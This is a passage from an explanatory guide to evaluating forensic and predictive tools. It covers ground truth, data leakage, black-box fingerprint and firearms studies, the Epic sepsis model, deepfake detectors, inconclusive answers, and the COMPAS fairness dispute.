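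The evaluator then has three honest options for each relevant factor. They can test it, which makes it an *evaluation factor*. They can narrow the claim, for instance to frontal images. Or they can list the factor on the card as a known gap. A developer who keeps the broad claim and drops the factor without saying so implies that the tool works in conditions nobody has tested.

When the conditions are groups of people, the evaluator also has to decide whose labels to use. Custody records may contain a person's own description of their ethnicity or an officer's impression, and the two can disagree. Self-identified labels suit a test of whether the tool disadvantages members of a certain group. If the evaluator suspects that the software has trouble with dark skin in poor light, a skin tone rating is closer to the suspected cause than either ethnic label.

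Where neither kind of label is available, Mitchell and colleagues suggest using public figures whose identities are publicly known. This has a drawback for forensic tools, since official portraits look very different from stills from a shop camera.

Wrong labels also tend to hide differences. Suppose a tool misses 2 per cent of people in group A and 10 per cent in group B, and that a fifth of the people under each label actually belong to the other group. The measured miss rates will be:

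- Group A: 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 per cent
- Group B: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 per cent

The true gap of 8 percentage points shrinks to 4.8. This assumes that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the tool's mistakes. If the tool is also more likely to make mistakes on the people whom observers mislabel, the measured gap could be larger or smaller than the true one. Having two people label a sample independently gives some idea of how serious the problem is.

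### Crossing the factors

Suppose an evaluator chooses three ethnic groups, two sexes, four age bands and three levels of image quality. Reporting each factor separately takes 3 + 2 + 4 + 3 = 12 results. Reporting every combination takes 3 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 72, and adding two types of camera doubles that to 144. A test with 7,200 images would have 100 for each of the 72 combinations if they were evenly spread. Casework images are not evenly spread, so the rarest combinations may have too few images to support any conclusion.

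The evaluator therefore has to decide which factors are likely to act together. Image quality and ethnicity may well do so. GAO cites a 2019 study of face recognition in which the size of the differences between demographic groups depended on the system that captured the images. A tool might perform equally well for all groups in good photographs but not in poor ones, and separate results for ethnicity and image quality would not show this. Crossing ethnicity, sex and image quality takes 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 cells. Reporting the four age bands separately brings the total to 22 results, far fewer than the 72 needed if age were crossed as well.

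If the evaluator tests only some combinations of conditions, a fault confined to older women in poor-quality images could go unnoticed, so the card should list the combinations that were not tested. The evaluator should also decide which combinations to test before seeing any results, since someone who chooses afterwards can leave out those where the tool failed.

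## Building the test data and running the test

Once the claim and the conditions are settled, the evaluator needs test items with known correct answers. Most mistakes at this stage make a tool look better than it is, and they are seldom visible in the final percentages.

### Where the right answers come from

The *ground truth* is the correct answer for each item, known independently of the tool. Closed police cases are a poor source of ground truth because the accepted answer is usually an examiner's conclusion or a conviction, either of which may have relied on the same method being tested. A tool that repeats the examiner's mistakes would then score as correct.

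Testers can be much surer of the correct answers when they make the test items themselves. *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (Mansfield, 2023) describes how the UK's National Physical Laboratory did this to test the face-recognition software of two British police forces. The laboratory recruited 405 volunteers, photographed them, and sent them past police cameras in London and Cardiff during live operations. Staff scanned a barcode on each volunteer's badge after every pass, so they knew who had walked by and when. The software also matched members of the public to pictures on the test watchlist, but the testers discarded those matches because nobody could establish who the people were.

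The watchlist held about 178,000 custody photographs, which might have included some of the volunteers. If the software matched a volunteer to their own custody photograph, the testers would have counted a correct match as a false positive. They looked into six suspiciously high scores and removed four people from the watchlist. This check could find only the overlaps that the software had scored highly.

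Even a few wrong labels can distort the measured error rate when a tool rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a test has 10,000 pairs labelled as coming from different people, and 50 of those labels are wrong. A tool that correctly reports the 50 as matches and makes 10 real errors will appear to have made 60, so its measured false positive rate will be 0.6 per cent instead of 0.1. Testers can find such labels by re-examining the apparent errors. They should also recheck a random sample of the apparent successes, because correcting labels only among the apparent errors can never lower the tool's score.

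### Keeping the answers away from the tool

*Data leakage* occurs when a test gives the tool information it would not have in real use. The usual symptom is a result that is too good. In the simplest case, the developer trained the tool on some of the test items. Removing exact duplicates is not enough, because two photographs of one person, or two frames from one video, can be nearly identical. The developer should divide the data by person, finger or source video.

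If a vendor keeps its training data secret, an outside evaluator cannot check whether the test data overlaps with it. The best protection is to collect new test items after the vendor has finalized the version to be tested.

A tester can also cause leakage by adjusting the settings after seeing the results, because this starts to fit the tool to the test data. In the police study, the software at first recognised volunteers on 85 per cent of their passes. Mansfield's team then relaxed the face-detection settings for the London footage and ran it again. Recognition rose to 89 per cent, and false positives rose from ten to twelve in about 4,000 passes. Mansfield reports both results, but the summary quotes 89 per cent, and the team had no fresh footage to confirm the gain. An evaluator who expects to tune the settings should set aside part of the data for tuning and report results on the rest.

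### Matching casework and adding a harder set

The same study included about 4,000 searches with still photographs, and the software ranked the right person first every time. Police could not expect this result from blurred stills. Staff or the volunteers themselves took all the pictures, and they generally tried again if the first was out of focus or the person's eyes were shut. They also took the pictures within a day or two of the reference photographs, whereas a custody photograph may be years old. Mansfield acknowledges both limits and suggests further tests with poorer images.

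A test too easy to produce any errors also cannot reveal a difference between groups, yet the report calls the still-image search equitable because every group scored 100 per cent.

The test should also cover the same steps as the real work. CSAFE (2025), a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, describes a fingerprint test in which examiners used a database search. They made no false positives, and only two false negatives when the search returned the right candidate. But they reported no match for 41 per cent of the test prints even though the source was in the database. A test using ready-made pairs would have missed most of this problem.

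Mitchell and colleagues' second, harder test set can reveal faults that are too rare to show up in the realistic one. The police forces' real watchlists had fewer than 10,000 pictures, and at that size false matches were too rare to compare between groups. With 178,000 pictures and a deliberately low threshold, 33 volunteers had false matches. Of these, 22 were Black, although Black volunteers accounted for only 29 per cent of the passes. The testers then knew where to look for a fault. To estimate how often false matches would affect the public, they scaled the results down to a list of 10,000 at the normal threshold, which gave about one false match in 6,000 passes.

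The card should report the two sets separately. If the developer pools them, the overall error rate depends mainly on how many hard items the developer chose to include.

### Inputs the tool cannot process

The results have to include every item in the test, even those the tool rejects. Suppose an evaluator submits 1,000 images of people who are in the database. The tool rejects 200 because their quality is too poor and finds the right person for 760 of the other 800. Its success rate is 95 per cent for the images it processed but 76 per cent for all the images submitted. The second figure is the success rate an investigator would experience.

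False positives need different treatment because a rejected image cannot produce a false match. If the evaluator counts rejections as correct answers, a tool can lower its false positive rate by rejecting difficult images. The card should report the false positive rate for processed images only, alongside the rejection rate, for each group and condition.

In the police study, about 2,000 of the custody photographs supplied for the watchlist (roughly 1 per cent) failed to enrol, some because they showed the face in profile. The share could be much larger in a survey of poor camera stills.

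### The black-box study

In the black-box studies that PCAST called for, researchers score only the examiners' answers. As the National Institute of Justice explains, researchers treat the examiners' training, experience, technology and procedure as a single unit. The approach also suits proprietary software because the tester does not need to see the code.

The best-known example is *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011), a study by the FBI and the non-profit Noblis. A committee at the FBI's laboratory had recommended testing examiners' performance after the FBI wrongly identified a fingermark from the 2004 Madrid train bombing.

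The researchers paired 356 marks from 165 fingers of 21 people with reference prints. Of the 744 pairs, 520 came from the same finger and 224 from different ones. To make the different-finger pairs difficult, they searched an FBI database of more than 58 million people for prints that resembled the marks. The 169 examiners, who had a median of ten years' experience, each received about 100 pairs in a fixed order and had several weeks to finish.

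An examiner first decided whether the mark was good enough to use. If it was, they compared it with the reference print and reported a match, an exclusion or an inconclusive result. Examiners rejected the mark in 23 per cent of the 17,121 decisions. Among comparisons that used marks good enough for an identification, the main results were:

- False positives: 6 in 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, or 0.1 per cent.
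- False negatives: 7.5 per cent of comparisons of prints from the same finger.

Five examiners made the six false positives, and no two made the same error. A second examiner who did not know the first result would probably have caught these errors. False negatives were far more widespread; 85 per cent of examiners made at least one.

Surface and treatment may also have contributed to the study's false positives. Four of the five marks that led to them came from galvanised metal that technicians had treated with superglue vapour and light grey powder, compared with only 18 per cent of the marks in the different-finger pairs. Six such errors are too few to establish a cause, but a later test could vary the surface and treatment deliberately.

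Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 of the examiners about seven months later (*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 2012). The examiners repeated 89.1 per cent of their identifications and 90.1 per cent of their exclusions, and most of the answers they changed became inconclusive.

A larger FBI search system had since replaced the one used in 2011, which raised the worry that it would find even closer lookalikes. Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, tested this in a study that ran in 2022. Its published rates count every pair shown, including those with marks that examiners rejected, so the table puts the earlier results on the same basis:

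| | Published 2011 | Published 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | 169 | 156 |
| Pairs available | 744 | 300 |
| Responses | 17,121 | 14,224 |
| False positives, per cent of all different-finger pairs shown | about 0.1 | 0.2 |
| False negatives, per cent of all same-finger pairs shown | 5.3 | 4.2 |

Comparing the earlier headline figure of 7.5 per cent with 4.2 per cent would more than double the apparent improvement. The rise in false positives is also weaker evidence than it looks, because one examiner made most of them. Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the newer system had increased false identifications. Again, no two examiners made the same false positive, but another examiner repeated 15 per cent of the false exclusions, so a second examiner's check would not catch every false exclusion.

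To and Cuellar (2026), in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*, note that a file-naming error left the test with 149 pairs from the same finger and 151 from different fingers, instead of the planned 150 of each. Some participants also left comparisons unanswered. They could not skip pairs, which made it harder to avoid difficult ones, but those who stopped early may have differed from those who finished.

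Neither study measured ordinary casework. Most of the 2011 examiners were volunteers, all knew they were taking a test, and nobody verified their answers as a laboratory would. Ulery and colleagues considered slipping test items into real casework but thought this might be infeasible where examiners handle physical evidence. A laboratory that works from digital images could do it more easily.

### External validation and the Epic sepsis model

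An *external validation* is a test by people other than the developer, on data from another place or time. It makes it harder to choose favourable data and can reveal whether the tool relies on practices peculiar to the developer's sites. A well-documented example concerns sepsis, a severe response to infection that damages organs. Doctors need to treat it early, but its first symptoms are vague.

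Epic Systems, which sells patient-record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, meaning a patient with sepsis would get a higher score than a patient without it 76 to 83 per cent of the time.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, who had 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model missed 1,709 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. It still raised alerts in 18 per cent of all stays, and only about 12 per cent of those alerts were correct.

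Epic disputed the findings, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Much of the disagreement was about ground truth. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong by its own definition. But an alert is of little use to a doctor who has already ordered antibiotics, so the Michigan test was closer to the tool's purpose.

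Later work at Michigan showed that the result depended heavily on timing. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that, for 77,000 adults, the model's AUC was 0.87 when researchers included predictions from the whole stay, 0.62 when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they stopped at the first order for a blood culture. The model's predictions apparently relied on doctors' own suspicions, as reflected in the tests and treatments they ordered, which is a form of leakage that a search for duplicate records would not find.

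Other hospitals obtained different results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65. Chance could explain almost none of the variation between sites, so a hospital could not safely rely on Epic's figure or Michigan's.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient encounters in four health systems. Each site adjusted the model on earlier patients and tested it on later ones. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with Epic's 0.83 to 0.86, and the new version beat the old one at all four sites. When the researchers counted only predictions made before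 the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90.

This is a real improvement, but the headline figures leave out patients whom the model could not score. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available. They therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At each site they chose a threshold that caught 60 per cent of the remaining cases. The last column counts the excluded cases as misses:

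| Health system | AUC | Sepsis cases excluded, per cent | Alerts that were right, per cent | Share of all sepsis cases caught, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 30.1 | 13 | 42 |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 15.4 | 26 | 51 |
| Emory | 0.90 | 9.8 | 25 | 54 |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 20.0 | 20 | 48 |

The exclusion is defensible for measuring how well the model ranks patients it can score, but a hospital that wants to know how many sepsis cases the model will catch needs the last column.

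Because the system was in live use, clinicians could see the alerts and might order antibiotics and cultures in response. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert could make a patient more likely to meet that definition, and the alert would then count as correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis had not changed after the new version arrived, which makes a large effect less likely.

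Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* by studying a period when the model ran silently. They tested the version without local adjustment on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. When they counted one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they assessed predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alert, which made the per-stay result look better. The four-site study found a smaller drop, to between 0.75 and 0.86 over a four-hour horizon. In either case, the card has to specify whether it counts patients or predictions.

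### Deepfake detectors on real material

A *deepfake* is an image, video or recording that someone has made or altered with AI to look or sound real. Developers usually test detectors on research collections, where they know how each fake was made. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) instead used material from social media and files that people had submitted to a detection service. It contained 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

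The AUC of leading open-source detectors fell by 50 per cent for video, 48 per cent for audio and 45 per cent for images compared with earlier benchmarks. Halving even a perfect AUC of 1.00 leaves 0.50, which is what guessing would achieve. Commercial detectors did better but remained less accurate than human forensic analysts. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that no commercial system reached 90 per cent accuracy.

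Part of the gap came from how researchers had set up the open-source tools. In the original test, three open-source models reached only 61 to 69 per cent accuracy even after further training, against 82 per cent for the best commercial detector. In *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) retrained one of the approaches from that test with better-chosen settings and reached 81 per cent. A comparison between products is therefore unfair if the tester tunes one carefully and another hardly at all.

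Detectors still do poorly on unfamiliar material. *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (2026) assembled more than 50,000 video clips, including some from TikTok and YouTube, covering 26 ways of making fakes. Detectors that had scored 99.6 per cent on an older research dataset did far worse on fakes circulating online at the time. Courts and newsrooms should give little weight to the 99.6 per cent score, since they will mostly see material like that found online.

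Files collected from real circulation have weaker ground truth because someone has to decide whether each one is genuine. If the tester drops the undecidable ones, the collection will lean towards fakes that people can already recognise.

### What staged data can stand in for

A tester who makes the test items knows the right answers and can change one condition at a time. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, generated more than 500,000 deepfake images for a test designed to imitate real conditions. Fewer than half of the detectors had an AUC above 0.60. Simple changes such as JPEG compression, which shrinks an image file by discarding detail, could reduce performance significantly. A tester who compares results on the same images before and after compression can attribute a drop to the compression, which is much harder with files collected from the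 internet.

Synthetic items can also be used to test uses for which suitable data are hard to find and which would otherwise go untested, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest. For example, a laboratory could create DNA mixtures in proportions that rarely occur in its own cases.

Staged data cannot show how often each condition occurs in casework, and they include only the difficulties the tester thought of. Staging may also change how people behave. The volunteers in the police face-recognition study were told to walk through the camera's view and not to look down at their phones. The 89 per cent recognition rate therefore applies to people whose faces the camera had a fair chance of capturing, and someone trying to avoid the police might behave differently.

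For poor-quality images, Mansfield suggests degrading existing photographs in a controlled way. This would show roughly where accuracy begins to fall, but artificial blur may not resemble the combined effects of a cheap lens, movement and heavy compression. An evaluator can check by filming volunteers with shop cameras and comparing the results. If the tool does much worse on the camera footage than on degraded photographs with the same number of pixels between the eyes, the photographs are missing something important, and the evaluator should not use them to support a claim about casework in the card.

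## Choosing error rates for tools that give a yes-or-no answer

A finished test gives all four error rates, and different people need different ones. In the table below, *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of the tool's positive calls that are correct, which equals 100 per cent minus the false discovery rate.

| Who is asking | Question | Rate that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Police planning a search | How many of the people we want will the tool miss? | False negative rate |
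| Police with a list of positive results | How many of these leads are wrong? | False discovery rate |
| Judge deciding whether to admit a method | How often does it implicate the wrong person or object? | False positive rate |
| Juror who has heard that the tool found a match | How likely is this match to be real? | PPV |
| Patient with a positive result | How likely am I to have the disease? | PPV |
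| Patient with a negative result | Could I have the disease anyway? | False omission rate |
| Person with no connection to the crime | How likely is the tool to flag me? | False positive rate |

People can easily mistake the judge's rate for the answer to the juror's question. Someone who hears that a tool has a false positive rate of 1 per cent may wrongly conclude that a reported match is 99 per cent certain.

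### How the base rate changes a positive result

Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90 per cent (it finds 90 per cent of true cases) and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. An agency runs it on 10,000 cases. The results depend on the base rate, the share of cases in which the condition or match is truly present:

| Base rate, per cent | True cases | True cases found | False positives | Positive calls that are right, per cent |
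|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 900 | 90 | 91 |
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 99 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 100 | 8 |

The tool has the same error rates in all three rows. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, though, it can wrongly flag any of 9,990 people but correctly flag only ten, so false positives outnumber true positives by eleven to one. A police force would be near the top row if it used the tool only on suspects whom other evidence already pointed to, and near the bottom row if it screened a crowd. A low base rate also helps explain why only about 12 per cent of the first Epic sepsis model's alerts at Michigan were correct, since sepsis occurred in fewer than 7 per cent of the hospital stays.

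A hospital can estimate its base rate from past records, but forensic laboratories usually can't, because in most cases nobody learns the true answer. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, Guyll, Madon and colleagues (2023) therefore calculated predictive values for every possible base rate. They also reported how much each result changes the odds, which does not depend on the base rate. In the example above, a positive result multiplies the odds by 90 (0.90 divided by 0.01). Odds of 1 to 999 before the test become 90 to 999, or about 1 to 11, which is equivalent to the 8 per cent in the bottom row.

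### The dispute over inconclusive answers

So far the tool has always answered yes or no, but forensic examiners have a third option. When a gun fires, its parts leave marks on the bullet and the cartridge case. An examiner compares these marks under a microscope with marks from a known gun and can report an *identification* (the same gun), an *elimination* or exclusion (different guns), or an *inconclusive* result.

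Suppose examiners compare 1,000 pairs from different guns and report 10 false identifications, 340 inconclusive results and 650 exclusions. The false positive rate depends on what the evaluator does with the 340:

- If they stay in the total but do not count as errors, the rate is 10/1,000 = 1.0 per cent.
- If the evaluator leaves them out, it is 10/660 = 1.5 per cent.
- If they count as errors, it is 350/1,000 = 35 per cent.

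These invented figures are close to the results of a real study. Baldwin, Bajic and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of False-Positive and False-Negative Error Rates in Cartridge Case Comparisons*, sent cartridge cases from 25 new Ruger pistols to examiners, and 218 replied. Each received 15 sets, in which they compared one questioned case with three from a known gun. In five sets all the cases came from the same gun, and in ten the questioned case came from a different one. The answers were:

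| Truth | Identification | Inconclusive | Elimination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gun | 1,075 | 11 | 4 | 1,090 |
| Different guns | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 2,178 |

Baldwin and colleagues reported a false positive rate of 1.0 per cent and described the 735 inconclusive answers as correct.

Three later sets of results allow the same rescoring. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, deliberately made the task hard for 173 examiners by using steel-cased ammunition, which takes marks less readily than brass, and mostly guns manufactured one after another. Guyll and colleagues tested 228 examiners on cartridge cases from two models of pistol that had been in circulation among the public. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, discuss a 2023 proficiency test in which about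 280 examiners compared bullets. The table covers only comparisons of items from different guns, and for the proficiency test it omits an easy item from a different type of gun. The last three columns give the false positive rate, in per cent, under each rule:

| Study | False identifications | Inconclusive | Eliminations | Not errors | Left out | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin and colleagues, cartridge cases | 22 | 735 | 1,421 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 34.8 |
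| Monson and colleagues, bullets | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 66.2 |
| Monson and colleagues, cartridge cases | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 51.5 |
| Guyll and colleagues, cartridge cases | 5 | 323 | 572 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 36.4 |
| 2023 proficiency test, bullets | 161 | 407 | 272 | 19.2 | 37.2 | 67.6 |

The scoring rule can matter more than the choice of study. Examiners did slightly better on bullets than on cartridge cases under the rule that Monson and colleagues used, but slightly worse under a rule that leaves out inconclusive answers.

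The proficiency test is an outlier, partly because of its design. One gun fired all three bullets counted here, so an examiner who misjudged one was likely to misjudge the others. The 161 false identifications came from only 22 per cent of examiners. But an inquiry by the examiners' professional association found no mix-up of samples and concluded that the errors were genuine.

None of these figures is a safe estimate of the error rate in casework, because rescoring a study's results cannot correct flaws in its design. *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study of Forensic Firearm Comparisons* (2024), a review by statisticians, found flaws in the design and analysis of every study it examined and concluded that examiners' error rates remain unknown.

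### Who holds which position

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, surveyed the debate. There are five main positions:

- **Leave them out.** PCAST suggested in 2016 that researchers should base error rates only on conclusive answers. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, applied this rule to a study of handwriting examiners, and the false positive rate rose from 3.1 per cent (114/3,713) to 3.6 per cent (114/3,166).
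- **Keep them in the total, but not as errors.** Baldwin, Monson and their colleagues did this, as did the handwriting researchers. Replying to Kukucka, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Kukucka*, pointed out that their inconclusive answers did not count as correct either, because they lowered the true positive and true negative rates.
- **Treat them as possible errors.** Dror and Scurich argued in 2020 that an inconclusive answer is wrong if the material held enough information for a firm one. A panel of experts, or the consensus of the examiners in a study, would decide when it did. Dorfman and Valliant would prefer an objective measurement but regard inconclusive answers as potential errors until one exists.
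- **Treat them as eliminations.** Hofmann and colleagues proposed this, according to CSAFE, with separate error rates for the examiner and the process. For different-gun pairs it gives the same false positive rate as keeping them in the total. For same-gun pairs, every inconclusive answer becomes a false negative.
- **Report every answer.** Weller and Morris, Biedermann and Kotsoglou, Guyll and colleagues, and Swofford and colleagues all want researchers to publish the full table of answers against the truth.

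Arkes and Koehler argue that an inconclusive answer is a statement about the evidence, so it is neither correct nor incorrect and should not be scored as either.

One reason to be suspicious of inconclusive answers is that examiners can use them to avoid mistakes. *How to make better forensic decisions* explains this with two thresholds. An examiner reports an identification when the similarity is above the upper threshold, an elimination when it is below the lower one, and an inconclusive result when it is in between. Moving the thresholds further apart removes the hardest comparisons from the firm answers, so the error rate falls even though the examiner is no better at telling guns apart.

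Baldwin and colleagues' results show how much examiners differ in where they put these thresholds. Of the 218 examiners, 96 never answered "inconclusive" on the different-gun sets, while 45 answered "inconclusive" on all ten. Those 45 had a false positive rate of zero, but they also never ruled out a gun.

In the same study, examiners also gave inconclusive answers far more often for different-gun sets (34 per cent) than for same-gun sets (1 per cent). Smith and Wells found a similar gap, 32 per cent against 1 per cent. In Iowa State University's *Iowa State Researchers Blow Whistle on Forensic Science Method*, Smith argues that the examiners "almost certainly knew" that most of the pairs they called inconclusive did not match.

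At least part of the gap has a more innocent explanation. Guyll and colleagues note that examiners treat sufficient agreement between marks as proof that the same gun made them, but have no equivalent rule for disagreement. Wear, dirt or different ammunition can make the same gun leave different marks. Some laboratories therefore forbid eliminations based on fine marks alone, a policy that covered 7 per cent of the examiners in Monson and colleagues' study. An examiner who follows such a policy is not making a mistake, even if they think the guns are different.

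This is also a problem for Dror and Scurich's proposal. If a panel decided that a pair was too poor for a firm answer, an examiner who correctly eliminated the gun would be marked wrong. The panel could also be confident but mistaken. Guyll and colleagues prefer to judge answers only against the truth, which the researchers know because they fired the guns.

The debate over inconclusive answers began partly with fingerprints. In 2019 Dror and Langenburg called for criteria that would stop fingerprint examiners from using "inconclusive" to avoid difficult decisions. Older results may be impossible to rescore. For example, *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (2019) lists a 1996 study in which 130 examiners made no false positives, but the study did not report how many answers were inconclusive.

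### Why two error rates are not enough

Swofford and colleagues use two hypothetical methods to show the problem. One always gives an inconclusive answer, and the other is always right. Both have false positive and false negative rates of zero.

A subtler pair of examples shows what an error rate can hide when both methods are useful:

| | Identification, per cent | Inconclusive, per cent | Exclusion, per cent |
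|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, same source | 89 | 10 | 1 |
| Method A, different sources | 1 | 40 | 59 |
| Method B, same source | 59 | 40 | 1 |
| Method B, different sources | 1 | 10 | 89 |

Methods A and B both have error rates of 1 per cent, so a lawyer who knew only those rates could not tell whether an inconclusive answer favours the suspect or counts against them. It favours the suspect with Method A, which gives inconclusive answers four times as often when the sources are different, but counts against the suspect with Method B, which gives them four times as often when the source is the same.

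Real inconclusive answers in firearms work resemble Method A's. Guyll and colleagues calculate that if the two items compared came from the same gun half the time, 76 per cent of inconclusive answers for Beretta pistols and 98 per cent for HiPoint pistols would involve items from different guns. They conclude that prosecutors should disclose inconclusive results to the defence.

Swofford and colleagues would still let a laboratory criticise an examiner for an unjustified inconclusive answer. They separate *method performance* (how well the answers distinguish same-source from different-source pairs) from *method conformance* (whether the examiner followed the procedure). An inconclusive answer cannot be correct or incorrect, but it can be inappropriate, for example if the evidence met the procedure's written criteria for an identification. This addresses much of Dror and Scurich's concern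 while keeping opinions about the evidence out of the error rate, but it works only where the laboratory has written criteria.

The three figures in the invented example measure different things. The examiner has a 1.0 per cent chance of wrongly identifying an innocent owner's gun. If the examiner gives a firm answer about that gun, the answer has a 1.5 per cent chance of being wrong. The examination has a 35 per cent chance of failing to clear the owner. This last figure is worth reporting, but calling it an error rate suggests that examiners made 350 false accusations instead of ten.

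### Equal predictive value against equal error rates

An evaluator who breaks down results by group may want a tool's positive calls to be equally likely to be correct for every group, and may also want the error rates to be the same for every group. A tool generally cannot meet both goals if the base rates differ between groups.

For the proof, let *p* be the base rate in a group of *N* people, FPR the false positive rate, and FNR the false negative rate.

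- The number of true positives is *pN* × (1 − FNR).
- The number of false positives is (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR.
- By the definition of PPV, the number of false positives divided by the number of true positives is (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Putting the first two expressions into the third and solving for FPR gives the relation that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

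If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different values of *p*, the right-hand side differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The exceptions are trivial, such as a tool that never makes a false positive.

A tool might have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the group with a base rate of 0.5, 500 people are true cases and the tool flags 350 of them. Since only 70 per cent of the people it flags are true cases, it also flags 150 of the 500 others, which gives an FPR of 0.30. In the group with a base rate of 0.2, it flags 140 of the 200 true cases and 60 of the 800 others, so the FPR is 0.075. An innocent person in the first group is therefore four times as likely to be flagged as one in the second.

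A developer could remove this gap in FPR only by creating a gap in FNR or PPV. If the developer lowered the first group's FPR to 0.075 and kept its PPV at 0.7, the tool would miss 82.5 per cent of that group's true cases. If the developer instead gave both groups an FPR of 0.075 and an FNR of 0.3, the PPV would be 0.90 in the first group and 0.70 in the second.

### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict lay behind a well-known argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. Judges in Broward County, Florida, used it mainly when deciding whom to release before trial. The news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 and checked public records for new arrests in the following two years. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which treats scores of 5 or more as "higher risk",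 the results were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested, lower risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Not rearrested, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Rearrested, lower risk | 532 | 461 |
| Rearrested, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate, per cent | 51.4 | 39.4 |
| False positive rate, per cent | 44.8 | 23.5 |
| False negative rate, per cent | 28.0 | 47.7 |
| PPV, per cent | 63 | 59 |

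ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased. Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk score. Among those who were rearrested, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have a lower-risk score.

Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool was unbiased because a higher-risk score was about equally predictive for both groups. It said the error rates differed because the groups "happen to have different distributions of scores", and that the figures on wrong predictions were of no practical use to people working in criminal justice.

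ProPublica accepted that the different rearrest rates would put more Black defendants in the higher-risk category, but said that they did not fully explain the difference in ratings. COMPAS had rated 59 per cent of Black defendants as higher risk when 51 per cent were rearrested. For white defendants the figures were 35 and 39 per cent. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, told ProPublica that the system might be unbiased from the sentencer's perspective but biased from the defendant's.

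Both sides had calculated their figures correctly. Chouldechova showed that, with base rates of 51 and 39 per cent, a tool with equal PPV for both groups had to have unequal error rates. She also found that a large imbalance remained at a higher cut-off than ProPublica's, which some critics had called too low. The relation between these rates also gives a rough estimate of how much the base rate contributed. If the Black defendants' PPV and FNR stayed the same but their base rate fell to 39.4 per cent, their false positive rate would drop from 44.8 to 27.5 per cent, most of the way to the white defendants' 23.5 per cent.

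The gap can still do harm. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives every higher-risk defendant the longer of two penalties. Among people who will not reoffend, the groups' average penalties then differ by the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the longer penalty added 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about two and a half months more on average than their white counterparts. Northpointe's defence explains how the gap arises but gives these defendants no reason to accept it. If a high score led to extra support instead of detention, false negatives would be the bigger concern.

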